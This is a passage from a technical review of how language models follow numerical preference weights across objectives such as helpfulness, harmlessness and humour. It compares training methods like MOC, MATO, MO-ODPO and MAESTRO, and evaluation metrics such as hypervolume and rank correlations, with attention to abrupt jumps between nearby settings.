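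A high hypervolume is therefore poor evidence that a model responds to preferences, though researchers sometimes use it that way. In *One Policy, Many Styles*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained simulated humanoid robots to walk under five weighted style objectives. The robots' hypervolumes ranged from 0.10 to 0.32. The researchers take these values as a sign that the robots respond to the weights, because a robot that scored 0.5 on every objective regardless of the weights would have a hypervolume of about 0.03. But a robot that ignored the weights and scored 0.8 on every objective would have a hypervolume of 0.33.

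### What the correlations add

De las Heras Molins and colleagues propose Spearman correlation as the missing measure. For the conditioned agent, it varied widely between objectives.

| Game | First objective | Second objective | Third objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | clearing lines, 0.87 | dropping pieces fast, 0.73 | rotating pieces, 0.70 |
| Battle | gaining experience, 0.74 | avoiding death, 0.52 | destroying towers, 0.06 |
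| Snake | avoiding collisions, 0.96 | eating food, −0.16 | eating remains, −0.66 |

With 30 settings, the correlation between two unrelated quantities has a standard error of about 0.19, so the agent's results on towers and food are indistinguishable from those of an agent that ignores these two weights. An average over the objectives would hide both this and the fact that asking the snake to eat more remains made it eat fewer.

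The negative correlation may come from the design of the rewards rather than from the agent. In Snake, eating remains earns 0.01, eating food earns 0.1, and a collision costs 1. With 80% of the weight on remains and 10% on each of the others, remains are worth 0.008, food is worth 0.010, and a collision costs 0.1. An agent that maximised the weighted sum perfectly would still prefer food. De las Heras Molins and colleagues also suspect the reward design. A low correlation shows that the preference setting doesn't have its intended effect, but it doesn't identify the cause. The result also comes from a single agent, chosen for its performance rather than for how well the setting controlled it, so another agent might have behaved differently.

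### A language model trained to match rewards to weights

He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, brought this kind of measurement to language models. Their method, Multi-Objective Control (MOC), trains a single model, with the weights written in front of the user's prompt. It maximises

c₁ · (w·J) − c₂ · max(0, MSE(R, w) − 0.1).

In the first term, J holds one PPO training objective per reward, so w·J is the usual weighted sum. In the second, R holds the average rewards, and MSE(R, w) is the average squared difference between each reward and its weight. The penalty applies only when that difference exceeds 0.1. At each training step, the algorithm picks c₁ and c₂, which add up to 1, to make the combined update as short as possible. In theory, this gives a direction that improves both terms whenever one exists. He and colleagues use an approximation that keeps compute close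 to that of ordinary RLHF.

The penalty is an odd choice because it treats each preference weight as a target for the reward. A user who asks for 50/50 cares equally about two things and would be happy with rewards of (0.9, 0.9). But the average squared difference from (0.5, 0.5) is 0.16, the same as for low rewards of (0.1, 0.1), so the penalty applies equally to both.

He and colleagues scale each reward by subtracting the running average, dividing by twice the standard deviation, and adding 1, so an average answer scores 1 on every objective. A weight of 50% therefore sets the penalty's target one standard deviation below average, a weight of 0% sets it two standard deviations below, and even a weight of 100% sets it only at average. Any pressure to do better than average must come from the first term.

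The penalty can still help with control. For an 80/20 request, an average answer overshoots the first target by 0.2 and the second by 0.8, so the penalty pushes the second reward down four times as hard as the first. This spreads the outcomes apart but lowers quality somewhat. The same trade-off appears in a toy problem from He and colleagues, in which an agent divides its time between gathering wood and catching fish, and the two totals always add up to 100. At 80/20, MOC aims for 80 wood and 20 fish. If the user means the weights literally, as a weighted sum, that result is worth 68, while gathering only wood is worth 80. He and colleagues count the all-wood solution as a failure to follow the preference. The same disagreement about what the weights mean arose with evenly spaced settings.

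The main experiments used Llama-2-7B and two pairs of objectives, humour with helpfulness and harmlessness with helpfulness. Training covered eleven weightings, from 0 to 100% in ten-point steps. He and colleagues measured control with Kendall's tau, another rank correlation. It is the number of pairs of settings whose outcomes are in the right order, minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs.

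| Method | Tau, humour | Tau, harmlessness | Hypervolume, humour | Hypervolume, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOC | 1.00 | 1.00 | 14.2 | 10.2 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.78 | 0.91 | 6.7 | 9.3 |
| Separate model per weighting | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| Rewarded Soups | 1.00 | 0.96 | 6.1 | 8.9 |

Rewards-in-Context, like MOC, is a single model, but its prompts contain target rewards. MOC clearly follows the weights more consistently than it does. The other two methods do about as well as MOC on tau, so MOC's advantage over them lies in hypervolume and in needing only one trained model. (The method with separate models had only five weightings to put in order, which is an easier test.)

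A model can have a perfect tau even if its rewards collapse at some settings, because He and colleagues rank outcomes only by their angle measured from the point (−2, −2). Suppose a model's rewards are (1.0, 1.0) at 50/50 and (−1.0, −1.1) at 60/40. Both rewards collapse, but the balance tilts slightly toward the first objective, so the pair counts as correctly ordered. The hypervolume may not reveal the collapse either, since good outcomes at other settings can cover the same area.

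Removing each part of the training objective in turn gave a surprising result. These runs used Qwen2.5-7B and eleven weightings, which make 55 pairs.

| Training objective | Tau | Pairs in the wrong order | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both terms | 0.96 | 1 | 10.9 |
| Weighted rewards only | 0.56 | 12 | 6.3 |
| Penalty only | 0.02 | 27 | 1.9 |

The penalty alone provides no control, although that is its purpose. The scaling may explain this, since a term that mostly lowers rewards could ruin the model before differences between weightings appear. The weighted rewards alone provide some control, and combining them with the penalty works far better than using either one alone.

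MOC also handled weightings it had not trained on. He and colleagues drew four random groups of these weightings for each pair of objectives, and tau was 1.00 in all eight cases, compared with 0.6 to 1.0 for Rewards-in-Context. Judging by the possible values of tau, each group contained only five weightings. The test was also easy, because no weighting between 0 and 100% is more than five points from a multiple of ten. He and colleagues describe it as interpolation. The test shows that MOC has no large coverage gap with two objectives, but it does not show how MOC behaves between, say, 72% and 74%.

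Control was weaker with three objectives. Tau was 0.83 for harmlessness, 0.65 for humour and 0.51 for helpfulness. The average, 0.66, was twice that of Rewards-in-Context. Even an ideal model might not reach 1 here, since the result on one objective also depends on how the user divides the remaining weight between the other two.

All of these figures come from the same kind of small reward model that was used to train MOC, and the printed answers are less impressive. When asked "Which superpower would you not want?", the model set to 50/50 on harmlessness and helpfulness asked which superhero the user would rather be. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed some common superpowers and said goodbye. It answered the question only when helpfulness had no weight.

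### A perfect ranking can hide a jump

Rank correlations also record only the order of the results, not the distances between them, and this weakness matters more for stability. The table shows three invented sets of results on one objective as its weight rises from 0 to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points.

| Results | Spearman | Average slope | Largest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
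| 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.98, 0.99, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 0.01, 0, 0.02, 0.98, 1, 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The second model has a perfect Spearman correlation, although nearly all of the change happens between 40% and 60%. The third differs from it only by two swaps of 0.01, which no user would notice, yet its correlation is 0.11 lower. Spearman correlation can therefore drop because of tiny reversals but stay perfect despite an abrupt jump. Kendall's tau has the same problem. The gap ratio would show the jump, as it is 96 for the second model and 1 for the first.

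Huang and colleagues measure how strongly each objective responds to its own weight by averaging the slopes of all the steps in a sweep. With evenly spaced steps, the intermediate results cancel, leaving the last result minus the first, divided by the range of weights. The average therefore can't distinguish between different paths with the same end points. Their method also usefully measures how much the other objectives move, although part of that movement is legitimate because raising one weight lowers the other weights.

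Local checks can also miss a sudden jump if they look only at direction. *Where Paths Split* (2026), a study of how to adjust the moral reasoning of language models, reports the share of neighbouring settings between which the result falls when it should rise. That share would be zero for the second model. The same problem arises with sliders for image editing, and *FlowSlider* (2026) scores smoothness separately from direction. For every three consecutive images, it compares the distance from the first to the third through the second with the direct distance. This detects detours but misses a sudden jump straight toward the target.

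The weighted score can drop even when the outcomes are ranked perfectly on every objective. Suppose a model is tested at 0, 30, 70 and 100% helpfulness, with the remaining weight on brevity, and its outcomes on helpfulness and brevity are (0.20, 0.90), (0.25, 0.30), (0.30, 0.25) and (0.90, 0.20). Helpfulness rises at every step and brevity falls, so both correlations are perfect. But the outcome at 30% has a weighted score of only 0.285, while the outcome at 0% would score 0.69 under the same weights. Both middle settings perform very poorly, and this can't be detected from the correlations or the expected utility.

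### What a direct test would need

These failures suggest a way to test for instability directly, though it is an inference and not an established protocol. The tester can first sweep the preference weights coarsely from 0 to 100%, to check that the model responds to them at all and to find regions that need a closer look. The tester can then take steps of about two percentage points, including some between the weightings used in training.

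Each setting needs new answers, sampled several times per prompt. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measures whether fine-tuning has changed a model's behaviour. Before comparing two models, Kaplan checks the noise floor by comparing two independent samples from the same model, where the difference should be zero. The same check here would be to sample 74/26 twice and confirm that the test finds no difference. Lowering the randomness of the model's word choices is a worse way to reduce noise because it changes the behaviour under study. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) advises against doing this just to reduce variance.

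Neighbouring settings should be compared prompt by prompt, because scores usually vary much more between prompts than between two such settings. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows that on HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, the smallest detectable difference between two models falls from about 11 percentage points when comparing overall averages to 2 to 4 points when comparing problem by problem with repeated answers averaged.

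The tester should also score both sets of answers under the same weights, because changing the weights changes the score of even an identical answer. Scoring both sets at 74/26 shows whether the user who requested 74/26 would have been better off with the answers produced for 76/24. If the model were ideally trained, that user would not be, apart from a small allowance for the KL penalty. The tester should then score both sets at 76/24, in case the answers produced for 76/24 are the faulty ones.

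For example, suppose a model is tested on 200 prompts with the three answers from the first invented example: the full explanation (0.90, 0.20), the one-line answer (0.70, 0.80) and the muddled paragraph (0.55, 0.40). When the requested preference changes from 76/24 to 74/26, the model correctly switches from the full explanation to the one-line answer on 20 prompts, wrongly switches to the muddled paragraph on 10, and keeps the same answer on the other 170.

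| Prompts | Change in helpfulness | Change in brevity | Change in score at 74/26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 with no switch | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 that switch correctly | −0.20 | +0.60 | +0.008 |
| 10 that switch wrongly | −0.35 | +0.20 | −0.207 |
| Average of all 200 | −0.04 | +0.07 | −0.010 |

Average helpfulness falls a little as its weight falls, and average brevity rises as its weight rises, so a rank correlation would count this as a correct step. The average weighted score drops by only 0.010. A test of content alone would flag 30 prompts, 20 of them wrongly. The weighted score under fixed weights flags only the other ten if the noise is low enough.

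If a single answer's weighted score has a standard deviation of 0.08 when the prompt and preference are fixed, the difference between two settings with one answer each has a standard deviation of 0.11. About six of the 190 sound prompts would then show a drop of 0.207 or more by chance. With eight answers per setting, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 0.04. A drop of more than 0.12 would then occur by chance on only about one sound prompt in 700, and nearly all of the ten faulty prompts would show one. This step takes 4,800 answers, including a second batch at 74/26 for the noise check.

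If none of 200 randomly chosen prompts shows a drop, the true share of faulty prompts could still be as high as 1.5%, and the tester would need to report that limit. Kaplan also recommends trying the test on changes of known size. A tester could replace the answers to a few prompts with ones written for 30/70, then find the smallest share of replaced answers that the test can detect.

The last requirement is a second scorer, to rule out errors in the first. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* uses fixed formulas for attributes such as length and reading level, and these would be enough to check the brevity scores here. But the result on the ten faulty prompts depends mostly on helpfulness, which lowers the weighted score by 0.259 while brevity raises it by 0.052, so the helpfulness scores most need checking. A few people could do this by reading the ten pairs of answers.

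## Stating the preference to an ordinary model in a prompt

Most people who want a helpful but fairly short answer type that request to a model that usually has not been trained on preference weights. A change to the prompt's wording is easy to confuse with a change to the preference it states. Rewriting "80% helpful, 20% brief" as "four parts helpful to one part brief" states the same preference, so the quality of the answer should stay the same. Changing 80/20 to 78/22 states a slightly different preference, so the new answer should suit the new weights at least as well as the old answer would. A model can overreact to either change, or underreact to a change in preference by giving much the same answer whatever the user asks for.

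### The same request in other words

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, measured how far a model's accuracy depends on the form of the question. They altered the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks in four ways:

- Word-level changes add typos or stray spaces, drop small words such as "of", or split and merge words.
- Padding puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
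- Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory restatement.
- Paraphrasing has GPT-4o reword the question.

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost under the most harmful change of each type, averaged over the six benchmarks.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
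| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing is the closest of the four to restating a preference, and it did little harm to any model except GPT-5, whose loss is uncertain (95% interval: 0.7 to 12.4 points). The word-level losses are larger, but the test was severe because each word had a 50% chance of a typo under the default setting.

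As with the reward models tested on reworded answers, net losses undercount the answers that changed. Romanou and colleagues therefore also split the variation in correctness into a part that comes from the difficulty of the questions and a part that comes from the form of the prompt. They call the second part's share of the total "brittleness". Suppose a model gets 80% of all its answers right. Its brittleness is zero if it fails the same fifth of the questions in every version, and 100% if it fails every question in a fifth of the versions. Brittleness was about half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These figures are upper limits, because they ran each version only once, so any randomness in the answers counts as brittleness.

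Reasoning before answering made Claude Opus 4.5 only slightly less sensitive to the word-level changes. Three of them lowered its accuracy by 2.79 points without written reasoning and by 2.38 points with it. Reasoning also raised accuracy on the unaltered questions from 92.0% to 93.0%, so its main benefit was better answers overall.

All this is only indirect evidence about preferences, because none of the questions stated one. The benchmark also treats two prompts as equivalent if they have the same correct answer. A more formal version of a question therefore counts as equivalent, although it might reasonably get a more formal reply. And a multiple-choice score doesn't change when a reply becomes twice as long or much colder in tone, as long as the final letter is right.

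A programming test in the same study shows that the form of a prompt can carry over into the answer. Word-level changes to the prompt cut Qwen3-32B's success rate from 37% to 1%, largely because the model copied broken words such as "numbe r" into its code. The intended logic was often intact, but the code wouldn't run.

### Asking for a set amount of one quality

Tests of graded requests come closer to the second kind of change. Their prompts specify a level of some quality, such as formality 2 out of 7, rather than a weight. A change in level has a correct response. If the requested level rises by one point, the output's level should also rise by one point, which is a slope of 1.

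In *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) put such numbers in the prompts of Qwen3-8B and had GPT-5-mini rate the results on the same seven-point scale. The average slope was 0.32, so raising the request from 2 to 6 raised the rating by only about 1.3 points. Some of the shortfall could come from GPT-5-mini's ratings, which matched human ratings only moderately well and may have been too rarely at the ends of the scale.

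The judge can't be the only reason the model responded weakly to a number in the prompt, because another way of setting the level did better under the same judge. Zhang and colleagues took the difference between the model's next-word probabilities with and without an instruction such as "formal", then multiplied it by a number the user controls. This raised the average slope to 0.61 without any training, so the model could evidently vary these qualities more than it did when the prompt gave a number.

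A model trained on the requested levels can still respond weakly to them. In *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample*, Kim and Khalid (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO to match a requested emotional tone, from −1 (very unpleasant) to +1 (very pleasant). The slope of measured tone against requested tone was only 0.26, and a request for +1 produced an average tone of about 0.19. Yet the correlation between the two was 0.94, so a high correlation doesn't rule out a weak response any more than it rules out a jump.

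Kim and Khalid trace the weak response to the untrained model that wrote the training examples. It wrote several answers to each prompt, and even the most extreme of these averaged only 0.22 in strength, so the training had almost no strongly emotional answers to reward. Using more extreme requests and sampling more answers, with more randomness, raised the slope to 0.40. The scorer may account for part of the remaining gap, since it was trained on mostly neutral text and could underrate strong emotion.

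### Changes the user did not ask for

A model can change a text a lot in response to a request and still change it in the wrong direction. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* asked models to rewrite texts with instructions such as "slightly more formal" or "much longer". It used formulas to measure four attributes: reading difficulty, formality, length and variety of vocabulary. Each request named three of these, and the study compared the direction of the actual change with the requested direction.

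For Llama-3.3-70B, the median share of movement at right angles to the request was 0.72, where 0 means all of the movement was along the requested line and 1 means none of it was. This is an error of about 46°, with about as much sideways movement as movement along the line. Sideways movement includes changing the three named attributes in the wrong proportions as well as changing the fourth, so the task is close to balancing several weighted objectives.

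Some attributes also tended to change together. When asked only to make a text harder to read, Llama-3.3-70B also made it more formal. Its median distance from the target was 0.40 when asked to change both attributes in the same direction and 0.54 when asked to change them in opposite directions. A user who wants difficult but informal prose would therefore get a result further from the request than one who wants difficult, formal prose, even with equally clear instructions.

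Larger models and more detailed prompts brought the amount of change closer to what was requested but did little to reduce side effects. Choosing the best of four answers from Llama-3.1-8B brought its median distance from the target to 0.40, slightly better than a single answer from GPT-4.1 at 0.43. But each further doubling of the number of answers reduced the distance by at most 0.03. The selection also used the study's own formulas, which a user couldn't do for a quality like helpfulness.

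The study's measure of miscalibration doesn't distinguish too much change from too little. However, in a simpler test with two attributes, Llama-3.1-8B returned the original text unchanged for 13% of the requests, which is the one clear sign of too little change.

### Plateaus and jumps

Because an average slope can hide abrupt steps, a slope of 0.32 could also come from a single jump between two neighbouring settings.

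Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, found steps of this kind in Claude Haiku 4.5. Tabach told the model to increase the percentage of time that a group of architects spends on innovation, and the model had to choose the new percentage. The instruction used one of ten words for the size of the increase, from "slightly" to "drastically", and Tabach tried each word thirty times. When randomness was switched off, "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave 50%, "moderately" gave only 45%, and the stronger words gave 60 to 70%.

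The effect of each word also depended on the current share given in the prompt. At 0% or 5%, strong words led to a share about 40 points higher than weak ones. At 75%, all ten words gave 80%. At 89%, weak words produced small increases, several strong words produced no change, and "drastically" usually pushed the share to its limit. One word could therefore produce no change while another that most people would consider close in meaning produced the largest change possible.

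When Tabach asked for an exact percentage instead, the model set it correctly every time, but in that task it could copy the number into a field. An essay has no field for "80% helpful", so the model has to work out what the number means for the text, as Qwen3-8B had to do with "formality 2 out of 7".

### Changing the weights on two objectives

In *MATO*, Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested numerical preference weights. They listed the objectives in the prompt with a weight beside each and told the model to trade them off in proportion. On questions from Anthropic's public dataset, they lowered the weight on helpfulness from 100% to 0% in steps of 20 percentage points, gave the remaining weight to humour, and scored the answers with one reward model per objective.

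Prompting alone produced high scores, but the outcomes were poorly spread along the front. The same was true of OPAD, which amplifies the effect of such a prompt as the model generates text. Models trained for the task, including Rewards-in-Context and Multi-Objective Decoding, gave smoother and better-spread fronts but generally lower scores. Luo and colleagues suspect that prompting makes it hard for a model to determine the relative importance of the objectives, because they are all merged into one instruction.

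This result is harder to interpret than a low slope. Luo and colleagues judge the spread from a plot and don't report a measure such as the gap ratio. The outcomes could be badly spread because the model ignores the weights, which bunches them together, or because it jumps between two styles, which leaves them far apart. Uneven spacing also isn't necessarily a mistake, since an ideally trained model's outcomes can be unevenly spaced. Only a comparison of weighted scores could show that a prompted model follows the weights badly.

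### How MATO adjusts the weights

MATO is Luo and colleagues' own method, which replaces the single instruction with a calculation at every word. It needs no training and no separate reward model:

1. Run the model with no stated preference, with each objective alone, and with the full list of objectives and weights.
2. For each objective k, work out how much more likely its prompt makes the answer written so far. The logarithm of that ratio, times a constant, is the running score Rₖ.
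3. Replace each stated weight wₖ with one proportional to wₖ · exp(−Rₖ/τ), so that an objective that is doing well loses weight.
4. Combine the next-word predictions from the single-objective prompts, using the new weights, and multiply by the prediction from the full list.
5. Push the result further from the model's default behaviour in a series of small updates, then pick the next word.

The constant τ, which Luo and colleagues set to 1, controls how far the weights can move. Suppose a user asks for 80% helpfulness and 20% humour. If the running score for helpfulness is 1 point ahead, the working weights become about 60/40. If it is 2 points ahead, they become 35/65, which gives humour more weight than helpfulness.

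On a separate set of requests with four equally weighted preferences each, Qwen3-32B averaged 4.24 out of 5 with prompting alone and 4.63 with MATO. The average score for the preference each answer served worst rose from 3.92 to 4.12. Luo and colleagues also report much better trade-offs between helpfulness and humour than with any other training-free method. In one example, a story about nuclear physics is a factual account with a few jokes when helpfulness and humour are weighted 70/30, and a tale about a scientist fusing breakfast cereal when they are weighted 30/70.

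The method should make the effects of small weight changes less abrupt, because the weights enter a formula that varies smoothly instead of appearing only as text. They still appear as text in the full list, so some of the original problem may remain. The formula also weakens the user's control in long answers. Two objectives get equal working weight when the difference between their running scores reaches τ · ln(w₁/w₂), which is 1.39 for an 80/20 request and 1.27 for 78/22. The stated preference therefore gives a fixed advantage, while the running scores can keep growing with the length of the answer. Luo and colleagues recognise this problem. In a test on 100 requests, replacing the running total with an average that favours recent words raised the mean score from 2.76 to 2.88.

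The formula also implies a possible jump at the end of the range, because an objective with a weight of 0% can never gain weight, but one with 1% can. If a user asks for 99% helpfulness and 1% humour, humour gets half the working weight once helpfulness is 4.6 points ahead. The difference between 100/0 and 99/1 could therefore be large in a long answer. The experiment varied the weights in steps of 20 percentage points, which were too coarse to show this.

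### Weak responses with occasional jumps

There is evidence of both underreaction and overreaction, but more of underreaction. Requests for a level of formality or emotion produced a third or less of the requested change. Lee and colleagues' untrained LLaMA-2-7B also covered a much narrower range than their trained model when given the same preference weights. The best evidence of overreaction to a small change in meaning comes from a single task in which Claude Haiku 4.5 produced a number rather than a piece of writing. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may respond better.

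None of these experiments compared requests as close as 80/20 and 78/22. The closest comparison for a model not trained on preference weights comes from Mao and colleagues' experiment, where the SFT model's benefit from borrowing from neighbouring preferences rose sharply between 59/41 and 54/46.

It is also unknown whether a small change in the weights matters more than a change in how the user phrases them. Luo and colleagues tried three versions of the instructions around a preference and found that MATO's running scores ranked the objectives consistently 91% to 94% of the time. But they did not vary the description of the preference itself, and they compared the internal scores rather than the answers.

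Researchers could test this directly by wording both 80/20 and 78/22 in five ways and sampling several answers to each version. If every answer is scored under the same weights, the method Romanou and colleagues used to separate difficulty from brittleness would then show how much of the variation in weighted score comes from the preference, the wording and chance. If scores differ as much among the five versions of 80/20 as they do between 80/20 and 78/22, a user who adjusts the percentages is mostly seeing the effects of wording.

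## Choosing which preferences to train on

Stating preferences as percentages in a prompt often has little effect on a model that was never trained on such prompts. Training can strengthen the effect, but developers have to choose which preferences to include. A model trained mainly on preferences near 50/50 may handle requests at either extreme badly. Training mainly on extreme preferences may instead teach the model two kinds of answer and no compromise, so its answers change abruptly at some point as the requested preference moves gradually from one extreme to the other.

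### Drawing weights at random

Developers often draw a new preference for each training prompt from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random sets of non-negative weights that add up to 1. The distribution has one positive parameter per objective, called a concentration. With two objectives and concentrations α₁ and α₂, the chance of drawing a weight close to w on the first objective is proportional to

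w^(α₁ − 1) · (1 − w)^(α₂ − 1).

When both concentrations are 1, both exponents are zero, so every weighting is equally likely. Lower concentrations make extreme weightings more likely, and higher ones make weightings near the middle more likely. The table shows how often a draw falls in each of three ranges.

| Both concentrations | 40–60% helpful | 75–85% helpful | Over 90% on either objective |
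|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% | 8% | 41% |
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| 5 | 47% | 4% | 0.2% |

When both concentrations are 5, about two in every thousand prompts carry a request more extreme than 90/10. Unequal concentrations shift the average away from 50/50. The average weight on the first objective is α₁/(α₁ + α₂), so concentrations of 8 and 2 give an average of 80/20. Concentrations of 80 and 20 give the same average with a much narrower spread.

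### Collapse in opposite directions

*Conditional Language Policy* (CLP), a 2024 paper by Wang, Kidambi and colleagues, describes a method that applies the preference weights mainly through the model's parameters. It keeps a separate version of some parameters for each objective and combines the versions in the requested proportions. Rewarded Soups similarly combines models trained separately, but CLP trains all the versions together on randomly drawn weights. Wang and colleagues also tested a model that receives the weights in its prompt. According to Lee and colleagues, that model was especially sensitive to the training distribution and followed the weights better when the distribution was narrower.

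Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, chose the prompt anyway, because combining parameters anew for every request is expensive. Their method, MO-ODPO, puts a line such as "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2" before the user's question. It builds its training data as it goes:

1. Draw a weighting from a Dirichlet distribution, round it to one decimal place and write it into the prompt.
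2. Have the current model write two answers.
3. Score both answers on every objective, using reward models that don't see the weights.
4. Label the answer with the higher weighted score y⁺ and the other y⁻, and train on the pair with DPO.

The DPO loss for a pair is

−ln σ( β ln[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − β ln[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)] ),

where all the probabilities are for the prompt with the weights included. The loss falls as training makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely, relative to the starting model.

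The model learns about preferences only from pairs in which the better answer depends on the requested weighting. Suppose one answer scores 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.4 on a second objective, while another scores 0.6 and 0.5. The first answer wins only if helpfulness has more than a third of the weight. If one answer were better on both objectives, it would win at every weighting. Lee and colleagues point out that this method can therefore widen the range of outcomes only if the starting model's answers already differ along both objectives.

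The label also omits how much higher the winning answer scored, which could make switches more abrupt. In the earlier example with one purely helpful and one purely brief answer, the helpful answer wins every comparison when helpfulness has a weight of 51%. The DPO loss keeps falling as that answer's probability approaches 100%, whatever the value of β. Training on the weighted score with a KL penalty would instead leave the probability near 50% at β = 1. Limited training and shared parameters should soften the effect in practice, but the risk is a reason to test MO-ODPO for jumps on individual prompts.

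Gupta and colleagues trained models from PaLM 2, an older Google family, on two tasks. The first used Anthropic's conversations and rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. The second used summaries of Reddit posts and rewarded overall quality and factual consistency. They varied the concentration and found two forms of mode collapse, in which a model produces only one or two kinds of answer whatever the user requests.

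On the conversations, low concentrations produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but couldn't balance the two. Such a model will change abruptly at some weighting. On the summaries, high concentrations produced a model whose outcomes bunched around a single point, which makes it stable but useless for controlling the answers. The best concentrations were 1.0 for conversations and 0.7 for summaries. The same setting could lead to either problem, depending on the objectives.

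An abrupt change can be correct, as the ideal model showed. But models trained with higher concentrations gave balanced answers to the conversations, so the collapsed model could have learned to give them but did not. Its users got answers with lower weighted scores wherever a balanced answer would have beaten both extremes.

With a suitable concentration, MO-ODPO gave better trade-offs than a model trained on the same kind of prompt with ordinary reinforcement learning. When asked how to use a fake identity to get a job as a bank teller, the model trained with reinforcement learning suggested writing a fake CV at 80% helpfulness and refused at 20%. The MO-ODPO model advised against the plan at both settings, explaining the risks at length at 80% and briefly at 20%.

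### Letting training choose the distribution

Testing several concentrations for every new set of objectives requires training several models. Lee and colleagues' method, MAESTRO, adjusts the distribution during training instead.

Their argument starts from the fact that training on the average score can favour a change that hurts the users who already get the worst answers. Suppose a model scores 0.80 on 90% of the preferences drawn in training and 0.30 on the rest. A change that raises the 0.80 scores to 0.85 and lowers the 0.30 scores to 0.25 improves the average from 0.75 to 0.79.

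MAESTRO's objective is

max over θ, min over α, of E[ J(θ, w) ], with w drawn from Dirichlet(α).

Here θ is the language model's parameters, α is the list of concentrations, and J(θ, w) is the average weighted score of the model's answers when asked for w. The model is trained to raise this score, while an "adversary", a rule for updating the concentrations, shifts the distribution toward preferences where the score is low. Some other methods search for a bad weighting while generating each answer, but MAESTRO searches only during training, and users still get the preference they state.

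MAESTRO's prompt defines each objective, along with giving the percentages. It defines humour, for example, as brief, casual replies with playful asides. When Lee and colleagues removed these definitions, the model covered less of the range at the extremes.

Each round of training updates the adversary and then the language model:

1. Take eight prompts, draw a preference for each from the current distribution, and generate an answer.
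2. Score each answer on every objective. Replace each score r with a soft rank, which is the average of σ(r − r′) over the scores r′ of the other seven answers.
3. Multiply the ranks by the requested weights and add them up. Call the result R.
4. Update the concentrations so that preferences with a low R become more common.
5. Take 64 prompts, draw their preferences from the new distribution, and train the language model on the weighted scores with PPO.

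The update in step 4 multiplies each concentration by an exponential factor:

αᵢ ← αᵢ · exp(−η gᵢ), where gᵢ is the batch average of (R − b)(ln wᵢ − E[ln wᵢ]).

The step size η is 0.1 for two objectives, b is the average R in the batch, and E[ln wᵢ] is the average of ln wᵢ under the current distribution. (It equals ψ(αᵢ) − ψ(S), where S is the sum of the concentrations and ψ is the digamma function.)

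At the start of training both concentrations are 1, so E[ln wᵢ] = −1. For an 80/20 request, ln 0.8 is 0.78 above that average and ln 0.2 is 0.61 below it. If the answer's R is 0.2 below the batch average, that answer alone raises the first concentration by about 0.2% and lowers the second by about 0.15%. Later requests then give very slightly more weight, on average, to the first objective. A pass over 30,000 prompts in batches of 64 makes about 470 updates, so a consistent pattern can shift the distribution substantially.

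The ranks stop an objective with numerically large scores from dominating the adversary. But with ranks, the update only approximates the stated objective, and Lee and colleagues call it a heuristic. Rescaling each reward by its known range worked about as well, so the main benefit of ranks is that developers don't need to know the range in advance.

### Why the adversary keeps a spread of weights

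Without a limit on the distribution, the lowest average score would come from putting all the probability on the worst preference, so training would target only that preference. If 50/50 scored 0.40 and 60/40 scored 0.41, training would use only 50/50 until its score passed 0.41, then switch abruptly to 60/40.

MAESTRO avoids this by keeping every concentration between 0.001 and 100. With two objectives and both concentrations at 100, requests still vary around 50/50 with a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points, so the model trains on a range of nearby preferences. Lee and colleagues prove that, with two objectives, the lowest average score under these limits exceeds the true worst score by at most about 0.14L, where L bounds how fast the model's weighted score changes with the preference.

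This guarantee is weakest for a model with a sudden drop, because such a model has a very large L. Suppose the weighted score falls by 0.2 for requests between 72% and 74% helpfulness and nowhere else. Only 2% of requests fall in that range under the uniform distribution at the start of training, so the drop lowers the average by 0.004, far too little to detect in batches of eight. Even the narrowest distribution MAESTRO allows around 73% would place only about a fifth of its requests there. MAESTRO is designed to repair broad weak regions and could easily miss one this narrow.

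The adversary also favours the weightings with the lowest scores, rather than those where the model falls furthest short of the best possible score. In the two-answer example, the best possible score is 0.5 at 50/50 and 0.9 at 90/10. If a trained model scores 0.5 at 50/50 and 0.7 at 90/10, the adversary would favour 50/50, even though the model can only improve at 90/10. Targeting the shortfall would avoid this, but developers would need to estimate the best possible score at each weighting.

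### No fixed distribution worked for both pairs

Lee and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B on three datasets: Anthropic's conversations, the BeaverTails safety questions and Reddit posts to summarise. They tested two-objective models at eleven evenly spaced settings from 0 to 100% and scored the answers with small reward models.

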